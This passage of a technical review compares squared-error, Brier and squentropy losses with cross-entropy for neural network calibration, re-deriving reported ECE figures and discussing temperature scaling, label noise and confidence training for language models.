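It is more informative to split the entries by whether Hui and colleagues rescaled the squared error:

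| Version of squared error | Entries | Cross-entropy better | Average ECE, cross-entropy | Average ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (target 1) | 19 | 16 | 8.9 | 33.1 |
| Rescaled (target 10, 15 or 30) | 13 | 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

On the tasks trained with plain squared error, its average ECE is almost four times that of cross-entropy. On the tasks trained with rescaled squared error, the two losses have equal averages, but only because of one extreme entry, a small subset of CIFAR-100 on which cross-entropy has an ECE of 40.3%. Without that entry, cross-entropy averages 6.0% and rescaled squared error 7.3%. The arithmetic of the softmax would lead us to expect plain squared error to do worse than the rescaled version, but the two groups contain different tasks, so rescaling may not be the only reason for the difference.

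### The softmax ceiling

Plain squared error trains the correct output towards 1 and all the others towards 0. Hui and colleagues point out that a softmax turns even these perfect outputs into a low confidence. The correct class contributes e¹ = 2.72 to the sum of exponentials, and each of the other K − 1 classes contributes e⁰ = 1, so the confidence is

e / (e + K − 1)

For the ten classes of MNIST, this is 2.72/11.72, or 23.2%. The network is right 97.7% of the time, so if every output were exactly on target, the ECE would be 97.7 − 23.2 = 74.5%, close to the reported 75.0%.

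This ceiling is not a strict limit, because an output above 1 gives a higher confidence. But squared error penalizes such outputs, so on most inputs the confidence should stay near the ceiling or below it. The same subtraction can be tried on other tasks with plain squared error:

| Task | Classes | Accuracy | Ceiling | Predicted ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.7 | 23.2 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
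| text20, BERT | 20 | 80.8 | 12.5 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | 10 | 92.5 | 23.2 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| text5, BERT | 5 | 84.6 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 65.4 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| SST-2, BERT | 2 | 94.0 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| text8 | 27 | 73.2 | 9.5 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| enwik8 | 204 | 76.7 | 1.3 | 75.4 | 64.5 |
| QNLI, BERT | 2 | 90.6 | 73.1 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| QQP, BERT | 2 | 88.9 | 73.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 |

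The first six predictions are within four points of the reported ECE. The SVHN entry seemed impossible in the February 2023 preprint, where Hui and colleagues gave the network's accuracy as 67.0%. A ten-class softmax always gives its top class at least 10%, so a network with that accuracy could be underconfident by at most 57 points. They had mixed up the accuracies for SVHN and STL-10, and the corrected figure in the published version removes the problem.

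The QNLI and QQP results clearly do not fit. On QNLI, an ECE of 4.2% at 90.6% accuracy means that average confidence was at least 86.4%. In a two-class softmax, that requires an average gap of at least 1.8 between the two outputs, but squared error trains for a gap of 1. The QQP figures imply about the same gap. Either the outputs overshot their targets on most test examples, or the settings differed from those listed. Hui and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

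The entry for squared error on a subset of enwik8, with an accuracy of 47.3% and an ECE of 70.6%, looks like a mistake. Underconfidence can add at most 47.3 points to the ECE at that accuracy, so at least 23 points would have to come from overconfidence. That is hard to believe when the network's confidence should be about 1.3%.

The recurrent networks on two-class tasks depart from the formula because it assumes outputs of exactly 1 and 0. When the class is uncertain, the outputs are closer together, and the softmax then gives a lower confidence. One of these networks has an accuracy of 84.3% on QQP and an ECE of 24.6%, whereas the formula predicts an ECE of 11.2%. If its outputs were always 0.84 and 0.16, its confidence would be 66% and its ECE about 18%.

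### A larger target acts like a temperature

Rescaled squared error trains the correct output towards M instead of 1, which raises the ceiling to

e^M / (e^M + K − 1)

| Classes | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 94.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12.9% | 95.7% |

Hui and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-100. With plain squared error, a Wide ResNet was about 1.7% confident on every test image, below the 2.7% ceiling. With M = 10, the ceiling is 99.6%, and the network's ECE was 12.7%, compared with 17.9% for cross-entropy.

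M acts like an inverse temperature in the softmax. If training with M = 10 only made every output ten times larger, it would give the same probabilities as training with M = 1 and then temperature scaling with T = 0.1. In a deep network the match is only approximate, because the larger target also changes what the earlier layers learn.

This suggests a simple fix for the MNIST network. If its outputs are close to 1 and 0, dividing them by T = 0.17 before the softmax would raise its confidence to about 97.7%, the same as its accuracy. Searching for T in steps of 0.1, which is fine enough for most cross-entropy networks, would miss this value. The confidence would be nearly 100% at T = 0.1 and 94.3% at T = 0.2.

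A fixed M does not suit every task. Hui and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on 121 tabular datasets, mostly small tables of measurements, and used M = 5 throughout. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, the confidence ceiling is 94.3% and accuracy with squared error is 99.9%, so the predicted ECE is 5.6%. The reported ECE is 6.1%. On a dataset of the 26 letters, the predicted ECE is 12.8% and the reported ECE is 16.6%. Three of the four worst results come from datasets with 100 plant species each, where the ceiling is 60% and the ECE is between 49% and 56%. The choice of M therefore accounts for part of squared error's high average ECE on the tabular datasets (17.5%, against 11.8% for cross-entropy).

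The ceiling cannot explain the results on ImageNet, where M = 30 puts it at practically 100%. Squared error is still slightly worse calibrated there, by 1.5 points with ResNet-50 and 2.3 points with EfficientNet. Here the softmax confidences could be too high or too low, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

### One network, two verdicts

The two papers disagree about calibration largely because they turn the outputs into probabilities differently. Suppose a network trained with plain squared error outputs the true class probabilities for a blurred photograph, which are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These outputs are correct if read directly as probabilities, but a softmax turns them into 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25. The network would then count as badly underconfident, even though its outputs are the best possible under its loss.

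On MNIST, an accuracy of 97.7% and an ECE of 75.0% imply an average softmax confidence of 22.7%, since every prediction must have been underconfident. If the nine other outputs were near zero, the largest output was about 0.97. Read directly as a confidence, that is within one percentage point of the accuracy. The ECE of the raw outputs could be somewhat larger than this average gap, because errors in different bins do not cancel, but it would probably be a few per cent at most.

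Hu and colleagues' well-calibrated CIFAR-10 network would do just as badly if its outputs were read through a softmax. If those outputs lie near the simplex codes, a softmax over their inner products with the ten codes gives a confidence of about 25%. At 95% accuracy, the ECE would rise from about 1% to about 70% with no change to the network.

The large gaps are therefore weak evidence about squared error as a training loss, because they come from applying a softmax to outputs on the wrong scale. The smaller gaps on the rescaled tasks are better evidence, but they don't consistently favor either loss. Squared error has the lower ECE on CIFAR-100, as it did for Hu and colleagues, but the higher ECE on CIFAR-10 (13.4% against 10.0% with ResNet-18). The CIFAR-10 networks were much less accurate than those of Hu and colleagues (about 85% against 95%), so the two CIFAR-10 results may differ for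 reasons unrelated to how the outputs were converted to probabilities.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* argues that squared error on the logits cannot be compared fairly with cross-entropy because it defines no probability distribution over the classes. This is a good reason not to apply a softmax and treat the result as the network's own probabilities, but it does not rule out every comparison. Anyone who needs probabilities has to choose a read-out (a rule for turning outputs into probabilities) anyway, and the outputs that minimize expected plain squared error are the class probabilities. We can therefore compare each loss together with its read-out.

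A fair test would use the same architecture, training images and augmentation for both losses. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which compares a new loss with five others, also fixes the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the composition of each batch, so that only the loss differs. But a learning rate that suits cross-entropy can make training with squared error on raw outputs fail, so the test should tune the settings for each loss separately, with the same number of trials for both and the same measure on held-out data.

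The test should then remove differences in scale. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) addresses a similar problem in fitting more elaborate corrections to trained networks. The penalty that keeps those corrections from overfitting depends heavily on the scale of the logits, so the method first uses temperature scaling to bring them to a common scale. Doing the same for the two losses would mean fitting one temperature per network on held-out examples, using a grid fine enough to find values well below 1, and comparing ECE before and after. The squared-error network's outputs should also be read directly as probabilities, inverting the formula if k or M is not 1 and stating a rule for values below 0 or above 1.

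If a gap in ECE remained after fitting the temperature, it would be better evidence that training with one loss makes confidence less reliable for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Hui and colleagues ran this test.

### Squentropy

Hui and colleagues' main proposal is a loss that keeps cross-entropy and adds a squared penalty on the wrong classes only:

squentropy = −log p_c + [1/(K − 1)] · the sum of z_j² over all other classes j

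For the logits (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, cross-entropy is 0.41 and the penalty on the wrong logits is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5, so the loss is 0.91. The correct logit has no target and can grow without limit, but the penalty holds the wrong logits near zero. The loss has no settings to tune.

Hui and colleagues expect squentropy to reduce overconfidence because it pushes the wrong logits toward zero. Cross-entropy can widen the gap between the correct logit and the others by raising the correct one and lowering the rest. With ten classes, a correct logit of 5 and wrong logits of −5 give a confidence of 99.96%. If the wrong logits stay at zero, the confidence is 94.3%. In three image networks, the last layer's weights also stayed much smaller under squentropy than under cross-entropy throughout training.

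The penalty has a cost that the paper does not mention, which is that squentropy is not a proper loss. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for a class with true probability η_k,

p_k = η_k − 2(1 − η_k) · z_k / (K − 1)

so the best predicted probability differs from the true one unless the logit is zero. Take a class with a true probability of 0.9, and let the other classes share the rest equally. The best prediction under squentropy is about 0.73 with two classes, 0.82 with ten and 0.90 with 1,000. With few classes, then, squentropy would make an ideal network underconfident. It can still improve a real one, because cross-entropy networks tend to be overconfident and the penalty pushes the other way. Whether the two errors cancel depends on the task.

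Squentropy had the lowest ECE of the three losses in 26 of 32 entries, averaging 6.4% compared with 8.8% for cross-entropy. It had the best or tied-best accuracy in 24 of 34 entries, though most of the gains were small, such as 77.5% against 76.7% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. In some entries, squentropy was clearly worse calibrated than cross-entropy. One Librispeech model had an ECE of 7.1% with squentropy and 2.7% with cross-entropy, and EfficientNet on ImageNet had 6.8% and 5.6%, respectively.

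For most tasks, Hui and colleagues used the settings that suited cross-entropy, which makes the accuracy results more impressive, though they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 on SVHN and STL-10. They also tried multiplying the penalty by 0.1, which improved accuracy on 11 of 14 tasks, in one case from 77.5% to 78.7%. But this brings back a setting to tune, and they report no ECE for it. They did not apply temperature scaling to the cross-entropy networks, so it is unclear how much of squentropy's advantage in calibration would remain after that simple correction.

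On the 121 tabular datasets, the advantage is narrower:

| | Squentropy | Cross-entropy | Squared error (M = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Average ECE | 10.9% | 11.8% | 17.5% |

The published paper reports that squentropy is more accurate than cross-entropy on 86 datasets and better calibrated on 65. Chance alone would give about 60, so the calibration count is weak evidence. The preprint, which used a smaller network and a different training procedure, reported 94 and 83. Both versions list the same results for individual datasets, and these match the preprint's counts only if ties count as wins. Without ties, they give 82 and 77. The published paper's appendix was apparently not updated when the experiment changed, so readers cannot check the newer counts dataset by dataset.

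### Tests by others, and transfer

No fully independent test of squentropy's calibration appears to have followed. The closest is *Optimizing NanoGPT*, a student project that Belkin co-mentored. Muir, Talanki and colleagues trained a small language model on simple children's stories and measured its perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. The model reached a perplexity of 3.8 with cross-entropy and 5.2 with squentropy, even after the students tuned the learning rate, dropout and number of layers for squentropy.

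Their loss differed from squentropy by also penalizing the correct logit for departing from 1, with a weight of 65. A language model chooses among so many word fragments that a correct logit near 1 gives a tiny probability after the softmax. The added term therefore worked against the cross-entropy term, and the poor result may be weak evidence about squentropy itself. The project did not measure ECE.

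Nobody appears to have measured how well squentropy's features transfer to new tasks. They may transfer less well than cross-entropy's, because squentropy's penalty on wrong logits resembles the logit penalty that Kornblith and colleagues tested on ImageNet. That penalty grouped each class's features more tightly than plain cross-entropy did, and the features transferred less well. Squentropy doesn't apply its penalty to the correct logit, which may weaken the effect, so it would be worth testing its features before reusing them.

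## Squared error applied to probabilities: the Brier loss

Including the softmax in training removes the read-out problem. The Brier loss squares the difference between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot label, so networks trained with it produce probabilities in the same way as cross-entropy networks, and their calibration can be compared directly. The drawback is that the gradient almost vanishes when the network is confidently wrong.

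### Why the gradient vanishes

Take two classes. Let p be the probability of the correct class and z the amount by which its logit exceeds the other one. The wrong class has probability 1 − p, so both squared differences equal (1 − p)² and

Brier loss = 2(1 − p)²

The softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is

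−4(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = −4p(1 − p)²

For cross-entropy it is −(1 − p). The Brier gradient is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 4p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct class | Brier gradient | Cross-entropy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.999 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | −0.039 | −0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.324 | −0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.036 | −0.1 | 0.36 |
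| 0.99 | −0.0004 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

At p = 0.01, the Brier loss is 1.96 out of a possible 2, but its gradient with respect to the logits is only 1/25 as large as cross-entropy's. The softmax is so flat at this point that a small change in the logits hardly changes p. Squared error on raw outputs doesn't have this problem, because its gradient grows with the error.

With many classes, training starts in the flat region. If all K classes begin with probability 1/K, the gradient on the correct logit is −2(K − 1)/K² under the Brier loss and −(K − 1)/K under cross-entropy, so the Brier gradient is smaller by a factor of K/2. This factor is 500 for ImageNet and 2,250 for the 4,500 speech classes on which Golik and colleagues saw training stall.

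A higher learning rate cannot fully make up for this, because the gradient is also uneven. In the two-class case it peaks at 0.59 when p is 1/3, about 15 times its size at p = 0.01. Examples with intermediate values of p therefore dominate each update. This may be why Golik and colleagues had more success when they switched to squared error after training with cross-entropy, since few examples were still in the flat region by then.

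### Mislabelled examples

The weak gradient can help when the label is wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network has learned from other photographs to give "dog" a probability of 0.01. Cross-entropy produces a large gradient towards the false label, while the Brier loss produces almost none.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, study label noise with a related loss, the absolute error 2 − 2p_c, where p_c is the probability of the labelled class. The absolute error summed over all K possible labels is 2K − 2, whatever the network's output. Random wrong labels therefore only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, or 90% with ten classes. The sum for the Brier loss is not constant, but it stays between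 K − 1 and 2K − 2, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The two losses are closely related, because

Brier loss = 1 − 2p_c + (p_1² + … + p_K²)

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the sum of squared probabilities in the Brier loss doesn't depend on the label, and that removing it leaves a loss equivalent to the absolute error. But this term makes the Brier loss proper. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7 and the network gives it probability p, the expected absolute error is 1.4 − 0.8p, which is lowest at p = 1 rather than p = 0.7. Removing the term thus gives full protection against random label noise but worsens calibration.

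Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on six datasets after replacing some of the training labels at random, and tested them on clean labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs:

| Dataset | Training examples | Cross-entropy, clean | Brier, clean | Cross-entropy, 60% noise | Brier, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 (news) | 213,000 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 79.1 | 86.8 |
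| MNIST | 60,000 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 58.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 30.8 | 52.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews; 30% noise) | 20,000 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11,314 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Reuters newswire | 8,982 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 46.7 | 40.8 |

The Brier loss beat cross-entropy by a wide margin on the three largest datasets, made almost no difference on IMDb, and did worse on the two smallest. Their conclusion that it is more robust than cross-entropy and less robust than absolute error is therefore too general. Perhaps a network with few examples never learns the true pattern well enough to give false labels a low probability, in which case the Brier loss would not reduce their influence on training.

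### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues report the most useful calibration results and include both losses among their baselines. They trained four image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and one network on each of two text datasets, 20 Newsgroups and SST (sentences from film reviews). The best temperature for each network is in brackets, and all other figures are percentages.

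| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier | Scaled ECE, cross-entropy | Scaled ECE, Brier | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 (2.1) | 3.6 (1.1) | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 4.4 (2.3) | 4.7 (1.2) | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 (2.2) | 2.7 (1.1) | 20.7 | 20.6 |
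| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 21.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 (2.3) | 2.3 (1.1) | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 (2.5) | 1.1 (1.1) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 (2.8) | 1.3 (1.2) | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 (2.2) | 1.3 (1.0) | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 (2.4) | 1.5 (1.0) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 (1.4) | 4.1 (0.9) | 49.8 | 53.2 |
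| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional | 17.9 | 13.6 | 2.4 (3.4) | 3.2 (2.3) | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 7.4 | 9.0 | 2.6 (1.8) | 2.8 (2.5) | 12.9 | 12.9 |

Before temperature scaling, the Brier loss is better calibrated than cross-entropy in ten of the 11 rows, with an average ECE of 5.3% against 11.8% for cross-entropy. Scaling removes about 98% of this average advantage, leaving the Brier loss at 2.6% and cross-entropy at 2.7%, and cross-entropy is then better in seven rows. Someone who can set aside a few labelled examples to fit a temperature therefore has little reason to choose the Brier loss for its calibration on data similar to the training data.

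Cross-entropy also has the lower test error in eight rows. Most of the gaps are small, but its error is 2.4 points lower with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. The weak early gradient may explain the Tiny-ImageNet gap, since that dataset has the most classes, but a single row is weak evidence.

The temperatures suggest where the initial advantage comes from. On CIFAR, the best temperature for the Brier networks is about half that for the cross-entropy networks. A rough calculation predicts a similar ratio. Once an example is well classified, 1 − p is about e^(−z), where z is the gap between the logits. Under steady gradient descent, z then grows at a rate of e^(−z) with cross-entropy and 4e^(−2z) with the Brier loss. After a long time t, z is about log t with cross-entropy and ½ log(8t) with the Brier loss. This calculation ignores weight decay and treats each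 logit gap as a free variable, so the close match is partly luck. The prediction also fails on SST, where the Brier network needed the higher temperature.

The Brier loss kept one advantage after scaling, though it depended heavily on the network. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about unfamiliar images, either house numbers or photographs with heavy noise. With ResNet-110, the chance that a random house number got a more uncertain prediction than a random CIFAR-10 image was 95% under the Brier loss and 60% under cross-entropy, both after scaling. The Brier loss also did better on noisy photographs with both networks tested, by 4 to 9 points. But with a Wide ResNet, cross-entropy was better at detecting house numbers, 98% to 95%.

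Mukhoti and colleagues recommend focal loss, −(1 − p_c)^γ · log p_c, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Networks trained with their preferred version had an average ECE of 4.0% before scaling and 1.7% after, lower than with either baseline loss. This happened even though focal loss, unlike the two baselines, is not proper in general, so the true class probabilities do not always minimize its expected value.

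### When a proper loss does give calibration

Part of the explanation is that a network can lower a proper loss without becoming better calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that such losses split into a calibration part and a part that reflects how sharply the predictions separate cases. For the squared error of a single stated confidence, the split is

average loss = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

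where accuracy means the share of correct predictions at that confidence. A model that always states 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.16. A model that always states 1 and is right 95% of the time has a loss of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Its loss is much lower, even though it is overconfident by five points.

Błasiok and colleagues work out when minimizing the loss does bring calibration. Their criterion, that no adjustment of the predictions would lower the expected loss on fresh data, is too strict for real networks. They therefore consider only gentle adjustments, in which the correction changes no faster than the prediction itself. Call the largest reduction in loss from any such adjustment the gap. For squared error on probabilities in two-class problems, they prove that

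(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for every toss of a fair coin. Its expected squared error is 0.26, and changing the prediction to 0.5 lowers this to 0.25. The square root of this 0.01 reduction equals the model's smooth calibration error, 0.1.

A model is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment to its confidences would improve its loss much, even if it is far from the best possible model. Logistic regression can fail this condition because it cannot bend its S-shaped curve. A deep network can make a gentle adjustment with a few extra layers, so a network trained well on plentiful data has probably made it already. Błasiok and colleagues present this last step as heuristic, but they prove a version for models that exactly minimise the expected squared error plus a complexity penalty of weight λ. If an adjustment adds at most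 1 to the measure of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ, or 0.01 for λ = 0.0001.

Błasiok and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for cross-entropy, with adjustments that change the logit by at most 4, so the condition does not distinguish the two losses. They need this restriction because cross-entropy can grow without limit as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. If two inputs have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and a model predicts almost exactly 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but adjusting the probabilities could reduce its cross-entropy by an arbitrarily large amount.

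With limited training data, the two losses can differ in how close they bring a network to the condition. Temperature scaling is a simple adjustment of the logits. On CIFAR, it improved the cross-entropy networks a great deal and the Brier networks much less, so the Brier networks were closer to meeting the condition. The theory can explain this difference but could not have predicted which loss would do better.

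### Training language models with the Brier loss

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens (words or word fragments). Cross-entropy requires only the probability of the text that occurred, but the Brier loss requires the probability of every alternative, and there are far too many possible sentences to sum over. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* instead applies the loss to one token at a time, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary.

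Training from scratch with the Brier loss worked poorly, but fine-tuning with it improved models already trained with cross-entropy. The researchers started from an earlier checkpoint and changed only the loss, keeping the total number of training steps the same. BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, rose from 27.6 to 28.0 for English to German and from 41.9 to 42.5 for English to French. The gains were larger for LLaMA models fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Compared with cross-entropy fine-tuning, the Brier loss raised average BLEU over four translation tasks by 3.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

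This is consistent with the gradient of the Brier loss. When a model is trained from scratch with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the initial gradient on the correct logit is about 16,000 times smaller under the Brier loss than under cross-entropy. A pretrained model already gives many correct tokens a sizeable probability, so the gap is smaller for those tokens. The researchers also suggest that the larger early gradient helps cross-entropy.

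During Brier fine-tuning, the Brier score and BLEU improved while the logarithmic score worsened sharply. Lowering the probability of a token that occurs from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the cross-entropy loss by 4.6 but the Brier loss by only about 0.002, so a model can give rare words very low probabilities with almost no increase in Brier loss. This insensitivity to low probabilities also made label smoothing ineffective. On a set of ten smaller translation tasks, the best Brier result (34.5 BLEU, against 33.9 for cross-entropy with label smoothing) required adding a logarithmic penalty for probabilities that were too low. The evaluation covers text quality but not ECE.

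For classification, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, add the Brier loss to cross-entropy. They fine-tune language models to return a probability for each of several given answers, and they also train one model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the code of an earlier system called Kev, which uses cross-entropy alone. The data were the same in both cases, and each figure is an average over three runs:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Cross-entropy plus Brier | Cross-entropy (Kev's recipe) |
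|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test questions | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Accuracy, new questions from the training sources | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Accuracy, harder or reworded versions | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Accuracy, sources not used in training | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| ECE | 11.3 | 11.9 |

Adding the Brier loss made little visible difference to accuracy, transfer or calibration. The two recipes may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison of the losses. Gan and colleagues' own model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. Between the third pass and the eighth, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 8.2% to 9.3%, even though both losses applied at every pass.

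### Brier scores for stated confidence

Much of the recent interest in the Brier loss concerns models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a language model by reinforcement learning to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly states q = p, the expected reward works out to p², so a more reliable answer always earns more.

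This would not hold with the logarithmic score. The expected reward would become p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, falls to −0.31 at p = 0.27, and is positive only above about p = 0.65. A model could therefore expect a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 than for an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. The Brier loss is safe to combine with a reward for correctness because it is bounded, although the bound is a handicap early in classifier training.

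Training with this reward still doesn't guarantee calibration. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained this way stated an average confidence of 77.2% on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Further calibration training raised its confidence to 91.3%, close to its accuracy of 90.4% after that training, so the reward had probably left the model underconfident. Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary where the correct labels are known. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, argue that training directly on a proper loss leads to the same optimum without the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to the gradient.

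Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune directly on stated confidence. Their loss takes the model's probability for each possible statement from 0% to 100%, multiplies it by the squared error of that statement, and adds up the results. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the statement closest to its true chance of being right. They trained three models on 2,000 questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, and tested them there and on four others:

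| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | Average ECE on four new datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 42.1 | 31.5 | 25.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.7 | 10.3 | 38.0 | 21.0 |

The improvement carries over to new datasets, though with Llama and Ministral it is much smaller than on HotpotQA. The main comparisons are with the original models and with other ways of teaching confidence, so they don't test whether the squared form of the loss matters.

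These tests concern the transfer of calibration. Nobody appears to have pretrained an image network with the Brier loss and measured how well its fixed features work on new classes. The ImageNet study of nine losses applied squared error only to raw outputs. If squared error on raw outputs produces tighter clusters because its targets are fixed, the Brier loss should produce looser ones, since it sets no finite target for the raw outputs and its gradient fades even faster than that of cross-entropy once an example is well classified.
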